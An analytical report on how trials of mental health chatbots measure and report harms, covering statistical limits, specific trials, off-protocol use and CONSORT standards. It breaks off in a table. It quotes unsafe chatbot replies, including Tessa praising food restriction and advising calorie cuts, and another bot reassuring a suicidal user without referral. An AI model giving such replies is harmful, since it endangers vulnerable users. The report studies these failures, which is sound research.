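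The number of people behind a count of zero is often smaller than it seems. An Indonesian trial of an online depression programme, included in *The Safety of Digital Mental Health Interventions*, reported no adverse events among 313 participants. The rule of three gives an upper limit of about 1%, but if only half the participants received the programme, the limit for the programme itself is about 2%. Missing data reduce the number further. If the MindDoc trial had found no cases of some harm among its app users at six months, the right denominator would have been the 211 who provided data, not the 523 randomly assigned to the app, which raises the limit from 0.6% to 1.4%.

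How researchers detect harms can matter even more. If they detect only a fraction s of cases, the chance of recording none becomes (1 − sp)ⁿ, and the limit rises to about 3/(s × n). In the family therapy trial, research assistants heard about only 30% of adverse incidents spontaneously, so s would be 0.3. Recording no cases among 100 people would then rule out only harms that affect more than about 10% of people, compared with 3% if every case were detected.

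When researchers do not look for harms, s is unknown and may be close to zero, so the limit is meaningless. This applies to the online programme for people with HIV, whose 188 participants would otherwise give a limit of 1.6%.

Finally, a count of zero applies only to the period in which researchers checked for the harm. Junqueira and colleagues describe a trial of heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots but can cause a dangerous immune reaction 5 to 14 days after treatment starts. The researchers checked for it on days 1 to 5. Reviewers later excluded the trial from their analysis because the reaction had not had time to develop.

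More participants cannot compensate for a short follow-up. If a harm begins in the sixth month, following 1,200 people for one month will miss it, while following 100 people for a year might catch it. The European Medicines Agency's guideline states that most adverse drug events first appear within a few months, but it still requires some patients to take a drug for a year in case other events appear later. It is unknown whether harms from chatbots follow the same pattern. Dependence on a chatbot and withdrawal from friends would plausibly take months to develop, but the ChatMind trial lasted three weeks.

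### Should small trials count rare harms?

If a trial of 200 people can't detect a doubling of suicide attempts, its researchers might reasonably question whether counting them is worth the time. They could argue that trials should measure benefits and common harms, and leave rare harms to reports from people who use the product after its release.

Singh and Loke accept that randomised trials may not be the best way to detect rare, unexpected effects. They cite a review of the FDA's major drug safety actions in 2009, which found that about two-thirds relied on spontaneous case reports. Reports of aplastic anaemia, a blood disorder, in patients taking the epilepsy drug felbamate led to the drug's withdrawal, because the disorder was occurring several times as often as in the past.

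But case reports work best for events that hardly ever happen without the treatment. A report that a depressed chatbot user became suicidal is weak evidence about the cause, and nobody knows how many similar users were fine. Studying harms like this requires a control group. The European Medicines Agency's guideline similarly suggests trials large enough to detect an increase when a drug might add to an already high rate of illness or death. It also suggests more participants when a treatment's benefit is small, as it is for many self-help apps.

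A single trial sometimes picks up a rare harm. In a trial of pioglitazone, a diabetes drug, 14 of 2,605 people taking it developed bladder tumours, compared with six of 2,633 on placebo. The researchers dismissed 11 of the 20 cases because they had appeared within a year, which they considered too soon for the drug to be the cause. Singh and Loke disagreed. They excluded only one case, a benign tumour in the placebo group, and obtained a relative risk of 2.83 (95% confidence interval 1.02 to 7.85). They call this conclusive proof, which is too strong for an interval that starts so close to 1, but the result was a good reason to investigate further. Their reanalysis was possible only because the tumours in both groups had been counted and the figures published.

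Evidence of rare harms usually has to come from combining several trials. Pooling 14 placebo-controlled trials of varenicline, a drug that helps people stop smoking, showed a statistically significant increase in serious heart problems. Researchers, regulators and companies have disputed findings of this kind, partly because pooled results are fragile when events are few. Still, Hickey and colleagues report that some methodologists accept underpowered trials because their results can be pooled, if the researchers are fully transparent and minimize bias.

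Pooling about 22 trials the size of the Therabot trial would supply the 4,640 people needed to detect a rise in the rate of a harm from 1% to 2%. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of adverse events in clinical trials* covers far more than 22 app trials, but about two-thirds of them did not report adverse events. Some researchers also report only harms that affect at least a set share of participants, such as 5%. Junqueira and colleagues advise strongly against such thresholds, which remove the rare events that pooling could reveal.

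Pooling trials works only if they count harms in the same way. In the trials that Johnson and colleagues reviewed, reported adverse event rates ranged from zero to 11%, and detection methods included questionnaires and conversations with staff. An average of those rates would partly reflect how hard each team had looked for harms. Astill Wright and colleagues estimated that 80% of the variation between their mood-monitoring studies came from real differences between the studies rather than chance.

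Comparisons within trials are easier to combine. In the review of app trials, the corresponding figure was 75% for raw deterioration rates but 0% for the comparison between app and control groups. Within each trial, both groups shared the same definition of deterioration.

As Loke and colleagues explain, reviewers can include trials without any events when they pool risk differences but not when they pool relative risks or odds ratios. This is another advantage of the risk difference, but it also lets reviewers include trials that reported no events because nobody checked for them. Suppose researchers in one trial ask everyone about self-harm and find it in six of 100 app users and two of 100 control participants, a difference of four percentage points. Researchers in a second trial of the same size never ask and report none. Adding the two trials together gives six in 200 against two in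 200, so the apparent harm falls by half, to two percentage points.

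## What trials of language-model chatbots have recorded

Published accounts of the Therabot trial disagree about whether it had any adverse events. Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues (2026) write in *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* that it did, citing, for example, inappropriate medical advice from the chatbot, which staff had to correct 13 times. *Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care With AI-Enhanced Group Cognitive Behavioral Therapy*, a pilot study of a chatbot for students, reports that Heinz and colleagues noted no adverse events in the same trial.

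Both accounts could be accurate. Medical advice that a chatbot should not have given is an unsafe reply by the software, whereas an adverse event happens to a person. If a clinician corrects the advice before the participant acts on it, no adverse event has occurred. By the usual trial definitions, then, Olisaeloka and colleagues seem to have misclassified the 13 corrections. But someone who read only that there were no adverse events would not learn that the corrections had been necessary.

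Other secondary accounts report a further 15 occasions when staff intervened because a participant had expressed suicidal thoughts, but Olisaeloka and colleagues do not repeat this figure. If the figure is right, these 15 occasions are closer to adverse events, because they concern the participant's state rather than what the chatbot wrote. They are still hard to interpret, because one participant could account for several of them and there is no matching figure for the 104 people on the waiting list. Some of those people may well have had suicidal thoughts too, but they had no conversations for staff to read.

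### Why a trial needs both counts

Chatbot users can come to harm even when every reply is unobjectionable. For example, someone who talks to a chatbot for three hours every night may stop phoning her sister. Researchers who count only unsafe replies will miss this kind of harm.

Researchers who count only adverse events have a different problem because serious ones are rare. If one unsafe reply in 100 led to a serious adverse event, a trial with 13 unsafe replies would have only about a 12% chance of recording even one such event. Unsafe replies are more common, so counting them can reveal a danger before anyone is badly hurt.

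Nobody knows the true ratio. Researchers could begin to estimate it by recording when each unsafe reply occurred and what happened to the participant over the following days, but none of the trials described here seems to have published such data.

The two counts also need different denominators. Thirteen corrections among 106 Therabot users is about one for every eight people, which sounds alarming. If the chatbot had sent 50,000 replies (an invented figure), the rate would be one in nearly 4,000 replies, which sounds excellent. A trial report should give both the number of users and the number of replies.

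### The Limbic trial

The most systematic count of adverse events comes from *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI* (McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues, 2026), a trial of Limbic Care, a generative app made by the British company Limbic. The researchers, most of them from Limbic, randomised 540 American adults with symptoms of anxiety or depression to the app or to a digital workbook covering the same material. Every week for six weeks, they asked both groups about any "new adverse physical or mental health events". Participants who reported an event described it, and clinical researchers checked whether it met the criteria for a serious adverse event in the international standard for trials of medical devices.

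| | Limbic Care (322 people) | Workbook (209 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Reported at least one adverse event | 37.0% | 38.3% |
| Average number of events per person | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| Serious adverse events | 0 | 0 |

McFadyen and colleagues conclude that the app and the workbook had comparable safety profiles. That is a reasonable reading of the table, but a standard calculation gives a 95% confidence interval for the difference that runs from about 10 percentage points fewer people with adverse events in the app group to 7 points more. The events included infections, injuries and stress at work, and the article does not break them down by type for each group, so the app could have distressed a few people without this being visible in the totals.

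The protocol described a non-inferiority trial, but McFadyen and colleagues tested for superiority, which means looking for any difference between the groups. In a non-inferiority trial, researchers state beforehand how much worse a new treatment could be and still count as acceptable, then test whether the real difference is smaller than that. This design would have been better suited to a claim that the app is no more harmful than a workbook. McFadyen and colleagues also added a Bayesian analysis, in which the data were about nine times as likely if the groups did not differ in the proportion with adverse events as if they did. This supports their conclusion, although they had not planned the analysis in advance and it left out people with missing answers.

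There is little evidence on whether the events were related to the app. Of the 190 events in the app group, only one description mentioned the app negatively, from someone whose work stress it had not relieved. (The article gives this as 0.05%, but one in 190 is 0.5%.) But the weekly question did not ask whether the app had contributed, so people who thought it had may not have mentioned it.

The researchers relied on users to identify unsafe replies. Users could rate the chatbot's messages as helpful, unhelpful or harmful. Of 1,222 conversations with ratings, the article lists 615 as helpful, 105 as unhelpful and one as harmful. A therapist later judged the one rated harmful to be benign. The article does not explain the other 501 conversations.

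Even a complete set of ratings would be a poor measure of unsafe replies, because someone who believes his neighbours are spying on him will probably rate a conversation as helpful if the chatbot agrees.

### Woebot with and without a language model

*Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention* (Campellone, Flom and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that randomised 160 American adults to a generative or a scripted version of Woebot for two weeks. The researchers, all from Woebot's developer, read every generated reply.

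The participants did not know which version they had. In the generative group 66% guessed correctly, but only 34% did in the scripted group, so about two-thirds of each group apparently believed they were using generative AI. A scripted chatbot may therefore be the closest thing to a placebo in a trial like this, and using one largely removes the worry that people report more problems because they know they are talking to an AI model. A scripted chatbot can still help or harm people itself, so the comparison measures only what the language model adds.

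After the trial, two team members checked each of the 2,207 generated replies for medical advice, diagnoses, offensive language and answers to off-topic questions, and found none. By the rule of three, the 95% upper limit on the rate of such faults is about 0.14% of replies. But the replies went to only 81 people, and a limit based on people would be about 3.7%.

The team also noted four replies that passed the checks but were undesirable. Three were in Spanish, to a user who had written in Spanish. The fourth went to someone who felt hungover, and suggested that drinking too much "can mean having a good time and creating memories". That is harmless to many people but a bad thing to tell someone with a drinking problem. A reply can avoid all four faults and still be unsafe for a particular person, so a score of 100% on this review does not show that the replies are safe for every user.

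Campellone and colleagues report no serious adverse events and no adverse events related to the chatbot, but do not say how many other adverse events each group had. The one figure they give that can be compared between groups comes from software that checked everything users typed for signs that they clearly intended to harm themselves or someone else, or had recently done so. It flagged at least one message from about 25% of the generative group and 17% of the scripted group.

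With so few people, that difference could easily be due to chance. The overall level is more surprising because the trial had excluded anyone with a suicidal plan or intent. Many of the flags may have been false alarms, but the article does not report how many. Any correct flag would mark an event that a trial should count.

### Rosie and the mothers who got worse

Most of these trials lasted a few weeks. *Generative AI Chatbot Shows No Postpartum Mental Health Benefit* (Gallagher, 2026) describes one that followed 400 people for a year. They were pregnant or had a baby under six months old, and came from racial and ethnic minority groups in the United States. Half could use Rosie, a generative chatbot that answers questions about maternal and infant health, and the other half received a children's book every month.

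Rosie did not improve depression or anxiety. Participants started with few symptoms (their median PHQ-9 score was 3), so their scores had much more room to worsen than to improve, which makes the result useful evidence about harm. Average PHQ-9 scores ended 0.23 points lower with Rosie (95% confidence interval from 1.05 lower to 0.59 higher), so a sizeable average worsening is unlikely.

The Rosie trial could not rule out harm to a minority of participants. Moderate to severe depression was 1.28 times as common in the chatbot group, with a confidence interval from 0.70 to 2.36, which includes a more than doubled rate.

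One result was clearly worse in the Rosie group. Among participants who were pregnant when they enrolled, the Rosie group reported pregnancy complications at 1.40 times the rate of the control group (confidence interval 1.02 to 1.92). The researchers suggested that Rosie might have made people more aware of symptoms or more inclined to report them, that the groups might have differed from the start, or that the result might have been due to chance. The increase did not appear in their analyses of repeated measurements.

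A chatbot that answers questions about swollen ankles and headaches could easily lead more women to learn that they have pre-eclampsia, a dangerous form of high blood pressure in pregnancy. A higher count of complications would then reflect a benefit. The trial could not show whether this happened because it relied on participants' own reports for all its outcomes, but medical records might.

*Rosie en Español, a Chatbot-Delivered Intervention for Spanish-Speaking, US-Based Latina Mothers* (Norell, Marin Gutierrez and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller trial of the Spanish version, which randomised 30 women to the generative chatbot or the book club for three months. One woman in the Rosie group went from a PHQ-9 score of 4 to 12, or from minimal to moderate depression. Her 8-point increase exceeds the 6-point threshold for deterioration calculated earlier for a typical sample. Norell and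 colleagues treated her as an outlier and repeated the analysis without her, which raised the group's average improvement from 0.67 to 1.29 points.

Their main analysis did include her, and checking whether one person drives an average is good practice. But she is one of only 15 people who used the chatbot, and the article does not explain what happened to her. McFadyen and colleagues went further and removed nine people with extreme changes in symptoms from some exploratory analyses, reasoning that such changes were probably measurement error, as some may have been. Although extreme scores are a nuisance when estimating average benefit, a study of harm should investigate them first, and someone should have phoned these people to find out what happened.

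In the Spanish trial, babies in the Rosie group had also attended fewer of their recommended check-ups by the end, a median of 52% against 94% in the control group. Symptom scales would not detect this possible harm. The figures cover only 22 mothers, and the difference could be due to chance. In the larger trial, mothers' own postnatal check-ups were only slightly less common with Rosie (a ratio of 0.96, confidence interval 0.92 to 1.01). Still, trials of health chatbots should keep measuring attendance, because a mother who can get a reassuring answer at home might skip an appointment where a doctor would have examined the baby.

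### When staff watch the conversations

The trials differ greatly in who would have noticed an unsafe reply or a participant in danger.

| Study | Who or what watched |
|---|---|
| Therabot | Clinicians supervised all the chatbot's replies, and software looked for signs of crisis |
| Limbic Care | Software checked messages and replies; clinical researchers read the weekly reports of adverse events |
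| Woebot | Software checked messages and replies; staff read the generated replies after the trial |
| Rosie in Spanish | Software looked for crisis words and alerted staff, who followed up |

A clinician who reads the conversation protects participants better than the other safeguards do, but also makes the chatbot's harms harder to measure. When a clinician corrects bad medical advice, the participant is less likely to follow it, so the trial records fewer adverse events than the chatbot would have caused on its own. The clinician may also affect the measured benefits. According to Gallagher, depression scores in the Therabot group had fallen by 7.93 points after eight weeks, compared with 4.22 on the waiting list, but some of that difference may be due to the staff. Participants who know that a professional is reading might also take the conversation more seriously, or hold things back.

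Monitoring can raise the count as well as lower it. Staff who read every conversation will learn about more suicidal thoughts, but only in the chatbot group. The two effects may not cancel out.

Ordinary use could differ greatly from the trial. If Therabot had a million similar users and needed corrections at the same rate, staff would have to make more than 120,000 corrections in a comparable period. Olisaeloka and colleagues doubt that anyone could review every exchange at large scale, and suggest that software flag the riskier conversations for people to check.

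In the Woebot trial, an automatic filter kept messages it flagged as concerning from reaching the language model, and users saw an offer of helplines instead. The Spanish version of Rosie also bypassed its model when it detected crisis words. So neither trial shows how the language model would have answered the messages where a bad reply could do the most damage. Filtering is less of a problem than staff involvement, because a filter is part of the product and can remain in place after the trial, but the findings apply only while it does.

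Staff should still monitor these trials, because it would be indefensible to leave a suicidal participant unobserved for the sake of cleaner data. Close monitoring also means that someone has read the chatbot's replies. A closely monitored trial's count of adverse events may be too low, but its count of unsafe replies should be better than that of a trial without such review.

Researchers could learn more from the arrangement if the safeguards planned for the released product acted first and clinicians stepped in only when those failed. The number of times clinicians stepped in would then provide an estimate of what the product would miss without them. Several small studies already record part of this information. In *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*, a pilot study of a generative chatbot, 8% of participants set off an automatic safety alert. Staff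 reviewed every alert within two hours and decided that none required contacting the participant.

That shows how many alerts were unnecessary by the study's own criteria, but not how many dangerous conversations produced no alert. To find those, someone, ideally from outside the company, has to read a sample of the conversations that the software didn't flag. *Automated Safety Testing and Reporting Application for Conversational Safety Monitoring* argues for continuous, independent oversight of generative chatbots, partly because users may turn to them in a crisis or credit them with clinical authority. Continuing oversight after release would also narrow the gap between what a trial tests and what people later use.

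### What the reviews extracted

The review by Olisaeloka and colleagues covers 21 studies of generative mental health chatbots from 11 countries, including prototypes, feasibility studies and randomised trials. They reported their findings in two articles, one on safety and one on design and user experience. The second appears to be the scoping review of 21 studies that *npj Digital Medicine* published in July 2026.

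None of the 21 studies defined adverse events, and only two, the Therabot and Woebot trials, described a formal process for monitoring them. No study used a validated instrument for harms specific to generative AI, such as false information or a failure to respond to a crisis. Some problems still emerged. A chatbot called HopeBot answered simulated suicidal messages with general reassurance and did not direct the user to emergency care, and another chatbot cited articles that do not exist. The reviewers last searched for studies in July 2025, too early to include the Limbic trial.

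Olisaeloka and colleagues conclude that chatbots with several layers of protection appeared to consistently outperform simpler ones. This is plausible, but these studies are weak evidence for it. They tested different chatbots on different people, and most had no human monitoring during use, so a chatbot could have no recorded harms because nobody was checking for them.

Meta-analyses of chatbot trials have concentrated on benefit. *Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots as Therapeutic Tools* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) set out to describe the chatbots and studies and to estimate effectiveness; neither aim covered harm. *Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a meta-analysis published in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* in November 2026. The meta-analysis covered 20 randomised trials, 14 of which it rated at high risk of bias, and found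 a small reduction in depression and no clear effect on anxiety. On harm, Yesil mentions only that the trials had "minimal safety reporting", and gives no pooled figure for adverse events or deterioration.

An earlier narrative review, *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots*, covered both scripted and generative chatbots and checked each study for adverse events. No study reported a serious adverse event directly attributable to a chatbot, but the review lists adverse events as "NR" (not reported) for many of the studies.

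Even where nobody recorded adverse events, reviewers could pool data on deterioration, because most of these trials measured depression before and after with a standard questionnaire. To do for generative chatbots what Karyotaki and colleagues did for self-guided programmes, reviewers would need the trial teams, many of them employed by the developers, to share their data. Unsafe replies would be harder to compare because reviewers would need to read the conversations, and participants may not have agreed to that.

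## Use outside the protocol and people left out of trials

The results of chatbot trials apply best to people who resemble the participants and use the product as the researchers asked. Once a product is available to everyone, some people open it at four in the morning, ask it about problems it was not built for, or keep using it for years. Off-protocol use is any use of an intervention that the trial protocol did not provide for, whether because of who uses it, how they use it, how much, or in what situation. The examples below come from an imaginary eight-week trial of a chatbot for mild depression.

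| Kind of off-protocol use | Example | Why the researchers might miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Far more use than prescribed | A participant talks to the chatbot for three hours every night | They check only that people use it enough |
| Use in a crisis | Someone turns to it after taking an overdose | They excluded people at risk of suicide |
| Use for another condition | A user asks whether the voices she hears are real | Their questionnaire covers only depression |
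| Continued use after the trial | A participant still relies on it a year later | Follow-up has ended |
| Use by excluded people | A man with bipolar disorder downloads the released app | Nobody like him took part |
| Use of a second chatbot | A control participant confides in ChatGPT | They do not ask |

Researchers usually pay more attention to non-adherence, which in practice means doing less than the protocol asks, than to overuse. In the ChatMind trial, Kuta and colleagues asked for three sessions a week and accepted any larger number as valid, so someone who started 30 a week would have met the requirement. They could not track how long participants talked to either chatbot. *AI Versus Human-Delivered Online Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Anxiety Symptoms* avoided the problem by opening its chatbot only at scheduled session times. This standardised the treatment, but the trial therefore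 provides no evidence about what happens when anxious people can use the chatbot all night.

Misuse is narrower than off-protocol use. It means deliberately using a product for something it is clearly not meant to do, such as tricking a chatbot into giving instructions for self-harm. A depressed person who opens a depression app in a crisis is hardly misusing it. It is also misleading to compare off-protocol use with off-label prescribing, in which a doctor prescribes a drug for a condition outside its approval. The doctor knows the patient and can stop the drug if it does harm, whereas a chatbot user usually makes the same kind of decision alone.

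### Do trials measure off-protocol use?

No review seems to count how many chatbot trials measure off-protocol use, or how many control participants talk to ChatGPT during a trial. The closest research concerns contamination, which occurs when people in the control group get the treatment or something like it. *A scoping review of the problems and solutions associated with contamination* covers many kinds of mental health trials. It found that researchers seldom report contamination, and that when they do measure it, the amount is often modest but varies widely.

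Trials handle outside chatbot use unevenly. Kuta and colleagues told their control group not to use any chatbot for psychological help, but they do not mention checking compliance in their description of that group. Campellone and colleagues report that 80% of participants in the generative Woebot trial already used AI when they enrolled, so some could easily have been talking to another chatbot during the two weeks.

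*Supporting mental well-being of healthcare workers using a mobile app* reports that, when asked, one of 18 people in the app group and two of 21 in the control group said they had used another mental health app. That is a good question for an app trial, but it would probably miss ChatGPT use, because few people think of ChatGPT as a mental health app.

A badly worded question can also overstate how many people in the control group used the intervention. In *Intervention to Increase Condom Use*, a trial of a sexual health website, 43.3% of the control group said they recognised images of the site. The researchers had no evidence that any of them had tried to access it, and concluded that the question was unreliable. In a chatbot trial, it would be better to ask both groups directly whether they had talked to any chatbot about their feelings in the past week, which one, and how often. The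 *CONSORT 2025 editable checklist* (2025) includes an item on the other care each group received, and these conversations seem to belong there.

Contamination can hide harm or even reverse the result. Suppose 2% of people become seriously distressed without a chatbot and 6% do when using the trial chatbot, a difference of four percentage points. If half the control group uses a general assistant that also distresses 6% of its users, the control rate rises to 4% and the difference falls to two points. If the assistant distresses 12% of its users, the control rate rises to 7%, and the trial chatbot appears to protect people.

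Whether chatbot use in the control group is an error depends on the research question. A health service may want to compare a new chatbot with ordinary life, in which many people already use ChatGPT. A control group that never used a chatbot would be artificial for that purpose, but the researchers would still need to know how much the control group used them.

### Excluded groups

Many trials leave out the people a chatbot seems most likely to harm. Of the 23 trials that Gómez Bergin and colleagues examined, 13 excluded people with more serious and enduring illness, 10 excluded people because of suicidality, and 7 because of substance misuse. *The Prevalence and Incidence of Suicidal Thoughts and Behavior* cites reviews in which 60% to 90% of digital trials for depression and anxiety excluded people based on suicide risk. *Methodological Challenges in Randomized Controlled Trials on Smartphone-Based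 Treatment in Psychiatry* reports such exclusions in 13 of 27 trials.

Mental health app trials often enroll people who are not very ill. Of the 169 trials in *Identifying what works in mental health apps through meta-regression analyses*, 71 studied people without a clinical problem and 64 people with symptoms below the clinical threshold. All but 14 of the 169 trials used samples without a second condition. *Self-help psychological intervention for young individuals during the post-COVID-19 era*, which tested a chatbot built on GPT-4, excluded four applicants because they had a history of mental disorder.

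Excluding people at higher risk can make a trial underestimate harm. Suppose 1,000 people use a chatbot, 100 of whom have recently had suicidal thoughts, and it harms ten of those 100 and nine of the other 900. A trial that excludes the 100 would measure a harm rate of 1%, but the true rate is 1.9% overall and 10% among the people left out. Recruiting more participants under the same rules would make the 1% estimate more precise without bringing it closer to 1.9%.

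Some exclusions happen after a trial has begun. Under the protocol of *Effectiveness of the Wellness Together Canada Portal*, a trial of a Canadian government-branded support website, researchers screen out people at risk of suicide, then withdraw any participant who has suicidal thoughts at a follow-up between weeks 4 and 24. New suicidal thoughts are among the most important harms such a trial could detect. The final report will omit this harm if it gives only the scores of participants who remained, but readers can still compare the groups if it also gives the number of these withdrawals in each.

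Screening itself can upset people. Gómez Bergin and colleagues describe an automated check that turned away applicants with more severe depression, some of whom felt "disappointment, frustration and a sense of exclusion." A trial that counts adverse events only after randomisation will not include these reactions.

There are good reasons to exclude vulnerable people from early trials, especially when no staff member will be in contact with them. Hall and colleagues accept this for a first test but argue that larger trials before wide release should include the people who will use the product. They point out that severe illness often goes undiagnosed, so people who are much more ill may use an app meant for mild depression. Including people at higher risk is difficult but possible. *The effect of a therapeutic smartphone application on suicidal ideation* reports an Australian trial that recruited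 adults aged 18 to 25 with suicidal thoughts in the past year. It excluded those who had attempted suicide in the past month or had ever been diagnosed with psychosis or bipolar disorder.

### Run-in periods

A run-in is a period before randomisation in which applicants try the treatment or follow the trial's routine. Junqueira and colleagues explain that researchers often use it to give every applicant the drug and exclude those who experience harms. The trial then estimates the effect of continuing the treatment in people who tolerate it, which can differ greatly from the effect of starting it.

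If 300 people try a chatbot during a week-long run-in before a trial and 15 leave because it distresses them, the researchers could randomise the other 285 and truthfully report no distress in either group, even though the chatbot distressed 5% of the people who tried it. Junqueira and colleagues therefore ask researchers to report harms during the run-in, along with how many people they excluded, why, and what those people were like. They cite a study of 470 trial reports from 2014. Twenty-five of the trials had a run-in, and most of their reports left out some of this information, usually the characteristics of the people excluded.

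Formal run-ins seem to be uncommon, but recruitment can have a similar effect. Only 20% of participants in the Woebot trial were concerned about AI use, compared with 52% in a national poll that Campellone and colleagues cite. People who have had a bad experience with a chatbot are probably less likely to volunteer to test another. The team did exclude anyone who had used Woebot before, which at least kept satisfied earlier users out of the sample.

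### Tessa, the eating disorders chatbot

Tessa was a chatbot that delivered Body Positive, a programme for preventing eating disorders. Its designers intended it for women aged 18 to 30 who were at risk of an eating disorder but did not have one. Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues (2022) describe its development in *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders*. They wrote its replies in advance and gave referral information to anyone who screened positive for an eating disorder.

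Of the 2,409 early users who sent Tessa at least one message, only 210 had completed the screening survey. The other 2,199 had arrived through social media. The team read the conversations and found that even scripted replies could praise harmful statements. One user said she had felt best about her body when she was underweight and could see her bones, and Tessa replied that it was "awesome" that she could recognise a moment of confidence. Another gave "Don't eat" as a healthy eating goal, and Tessa told her to pat herself on the back. The team replaced that praise with thanks for thinking about the question, but acknowledged that the new reply still did not address the plan not to eat.

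The later randomised trial, *Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention* (2021), assigned 700 women at high risk to Tessa or a waiting list. After six months, the chatbot group had slightly less concern about weight and shape (*d* = −0.19) and about twice the odds of remaining free of a clinical eating disorder (odds ratio 2.13, 95% confidence interval 1.26 to 3.59). This is also evidence about harm, since a chatbot that triggered eating disorders in many of these women would have lowered those odds.

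MDedge reported that the National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity, agreed to put Tessa on its website after the trial. In March 2023 the association told volunteers that it would close its helpline and expand its use of Tessa. According to Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice, raising fears about AI* (2023), Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had struggled with an eating disorder since childhood, asked Tessa how it supported people with eating disorders. It went on to advise her to lose one to two pounds a week and eat 500 to 1,000 fewer calories a day than she burned. She publicised the replies, and the association took Tessa down on 30 May.

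| | Randomised trial | Website in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Replies | Written in advance | Written in advance, with a feature that generated new answers |
| Users | Women at high risk of an eating disorder | Visitors who might already have one |
| Purpose | Prevention | Prevention, but promoted to people struggling with eating disorders |

Cass, the company that ran Tessa, added the generative feature in 2022. Its founder said the contract covered the change, while the association said nobody had told it about the change. The changed software was in effect a different intervention, and the trial could not have shown how it would behave. Chan and colleagues had recommended reading transcripts even after a program was finished, because later changes can introduce new faults.

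The generative feature may not explain all of Tessa's troubling replies. In October 2022, the head of another eating disorders charity complained that Tessa told her to choose "healthy" snacks over crisps. Cass said this reply was scripted, but Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, who helped lead the team that built Tessa, denied that her team had written it.

It is also unclear whether Tessa harmed anyone. The best-known replies went to people testing it, such as the psychologist Alexis Conason. According to the Houston Herald, she asked what her patients might ask at the start of treatment. Gizmodo noted that outsiders could not tell how many of about 2,500 users had received similar advice.

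### Should developers test only the intended use?

TheWrap's *Eating Disorder Chatbot Taken Down After Giving Weight Loss Advice* reports that the association blamed "bad actors" for tricking Tessa. That does not fit Maxwell's opening question, which was an ordinary one to ask an eating disorders charity. But the defence is part of a broader argument worth considering. Developers cannot test everything people might do with a chatbot. According to this argument, if they say clearly whom it is for and test it on those people, anyone who uses it differently takes the risk. A duty to test every use would also be so expensive that only the largest companies could meet it.

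The cost is a good reason to limit testing, but not necessarily to limit it to the intended use. Some unintended uses are easy to predict, and a trial's exclusion criteria are often the best evidence of this. Kuta and colleagues excluded people in psychiatric treatment to reduce the risk of distress. Researchers who write such a rule expect that some of these people would otherwise take part and might be harmed. If the product then goes on sale without the same screening, its developers can hardly say they could not have foreseen that people excluded from the trial would use it.

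The argument that users accept the risk is also weak in this setting. Someone with undiagnosed bipolar disorder does not know the warning applies to him, and a person in a suicidal crisis is unlikely to read the terms of use.

Almost anything looks foreseeable after it has happened. Developers could reduce this problem by listing likely off-protocol uses before release, based on their exclusion criteria, complaints and early conversations. In Tessa's case, the list would surely have included visitors with eating disorders and users who wanted to eat less.

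Developers can test foreseeable use without giving an unproven chatbot to suicidal people. Before the Woebot trial, staff played 42 invented users, each with a mental health history and a set of negative thoughts, to see whether the chatbot broke its rules. After such tests, developers could admit small numbers of people at higher risk, with staff in close contact. If a use is too dangerous even under those conditions, developers should block it and test the block. For example, Woebot's software redirected off-topic messages, which is much stronger protection than a sentence saying what the app is for.

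On balance, tests should cover foreseeable use, and the effort should depend on how common the use is likely to be and how much damage it could do.

### When there is no protocol

The distinction between intended and foreseeable use is much weaker for a general assistant. ChatGPT has no target condition, recommended number of sessions or end date, so a user who talks to it about her divorce every night for a year has not departed from any protocol. Its developers built it to discuss almost anything, which obviously includes emotional support.

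Intended use still matters in American law, which treats a product meant to diagnose, treat or prevent disease as a medical device but exempts "general wellness" products from that scrutiny (Kwesi, Cao and colleagues, 2025, *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns*). Two chatbots could therefore have the same conversation with the same person under different rules because of what their makers claim. Users may not notice the difference. Kwesi and colleagues interviewed 21 people who used general assistants for mental health support, and some wrongly believed that the privacy rules for therapists protected their conversations.

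A trial that sets a protocol for using a general assistant tests something narrower than everyday use. Kuta and colleagues told their ChatGPT group to talk to it three times a week, for at least ten minutes, as if it were an AI therapist. Their results provide little evidence about people who use it only when they are desperate, or for hours at a time, and some accounts of harm from general assistants involve long and intense use.

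*Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) studied American adults who already used chatbots at least weekly for their emotional health. Eight of them kept diaries for four weeks, recording when and why they turned to a chatbot and what happened. Eight people are too few to show how common any pattern is, but diaries like these can show which uses are ordinary. Those uses are a better guide to what needs testing in a general assistant than its developer's intentions are.

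## What the CONSORT harms standard would require of a language-model intervention

For years the main CONSORT checklist had a single item on harms. Researchers were to report the "important" harms, but they decided for themselves which ones were important. The CONSORT group added a separate checklist for harms in 2004, but few researchers followed it fully. Junqueira and colleagues collected 13 reviews that had checked a total of 522 trials against it. Depending on the item, between 9% and 69% of trials complied. Trials published after 2004 did only slightly better than earlier ones.

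Many authors probably never saw the harms checklist, because more than 500 medical journals endorse the main checklist but only a small fraction of them endorse its extensions. Some items were also hard to satisfy because they combined several demands. One covered how and when researchers collected information on harms, how hard they looked, how they judged causes, and what would make them stop the trial. Poor reporting can hide very serious events. Junqueira and colleagues cite research on psychiatric drug trials in which the published reports omitted more than half of the deaths and suicides.

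The 2022 revision, published in 2023, builds harms into the main checklist. It modifies 13 items, mostly by inserting the words "benefits and harms", and adds three, on unplanned outcomes (6c), omitted outcomes (17a2) and zero events (17c). In the first survey for the revision, 67% of the experts and patient representatives who responded wanted the two checklists merged.

The merger has since happened only in part. *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists five items that draw on the harms standard: the trial's objectives (7), how researchers defined and assessed harms (15), statistical methods (21a), dates of follow-up (23a) and results on harms (27). The checklist's wording supports this, but other requirements of the harms standard no longer mention harms or have been dropped. The table compares the 12 items that matter most for a chatbot trial.

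| Harms 2022 item | What researchers should report | In the CONSORT 2025 checklist |
|---|---|---|
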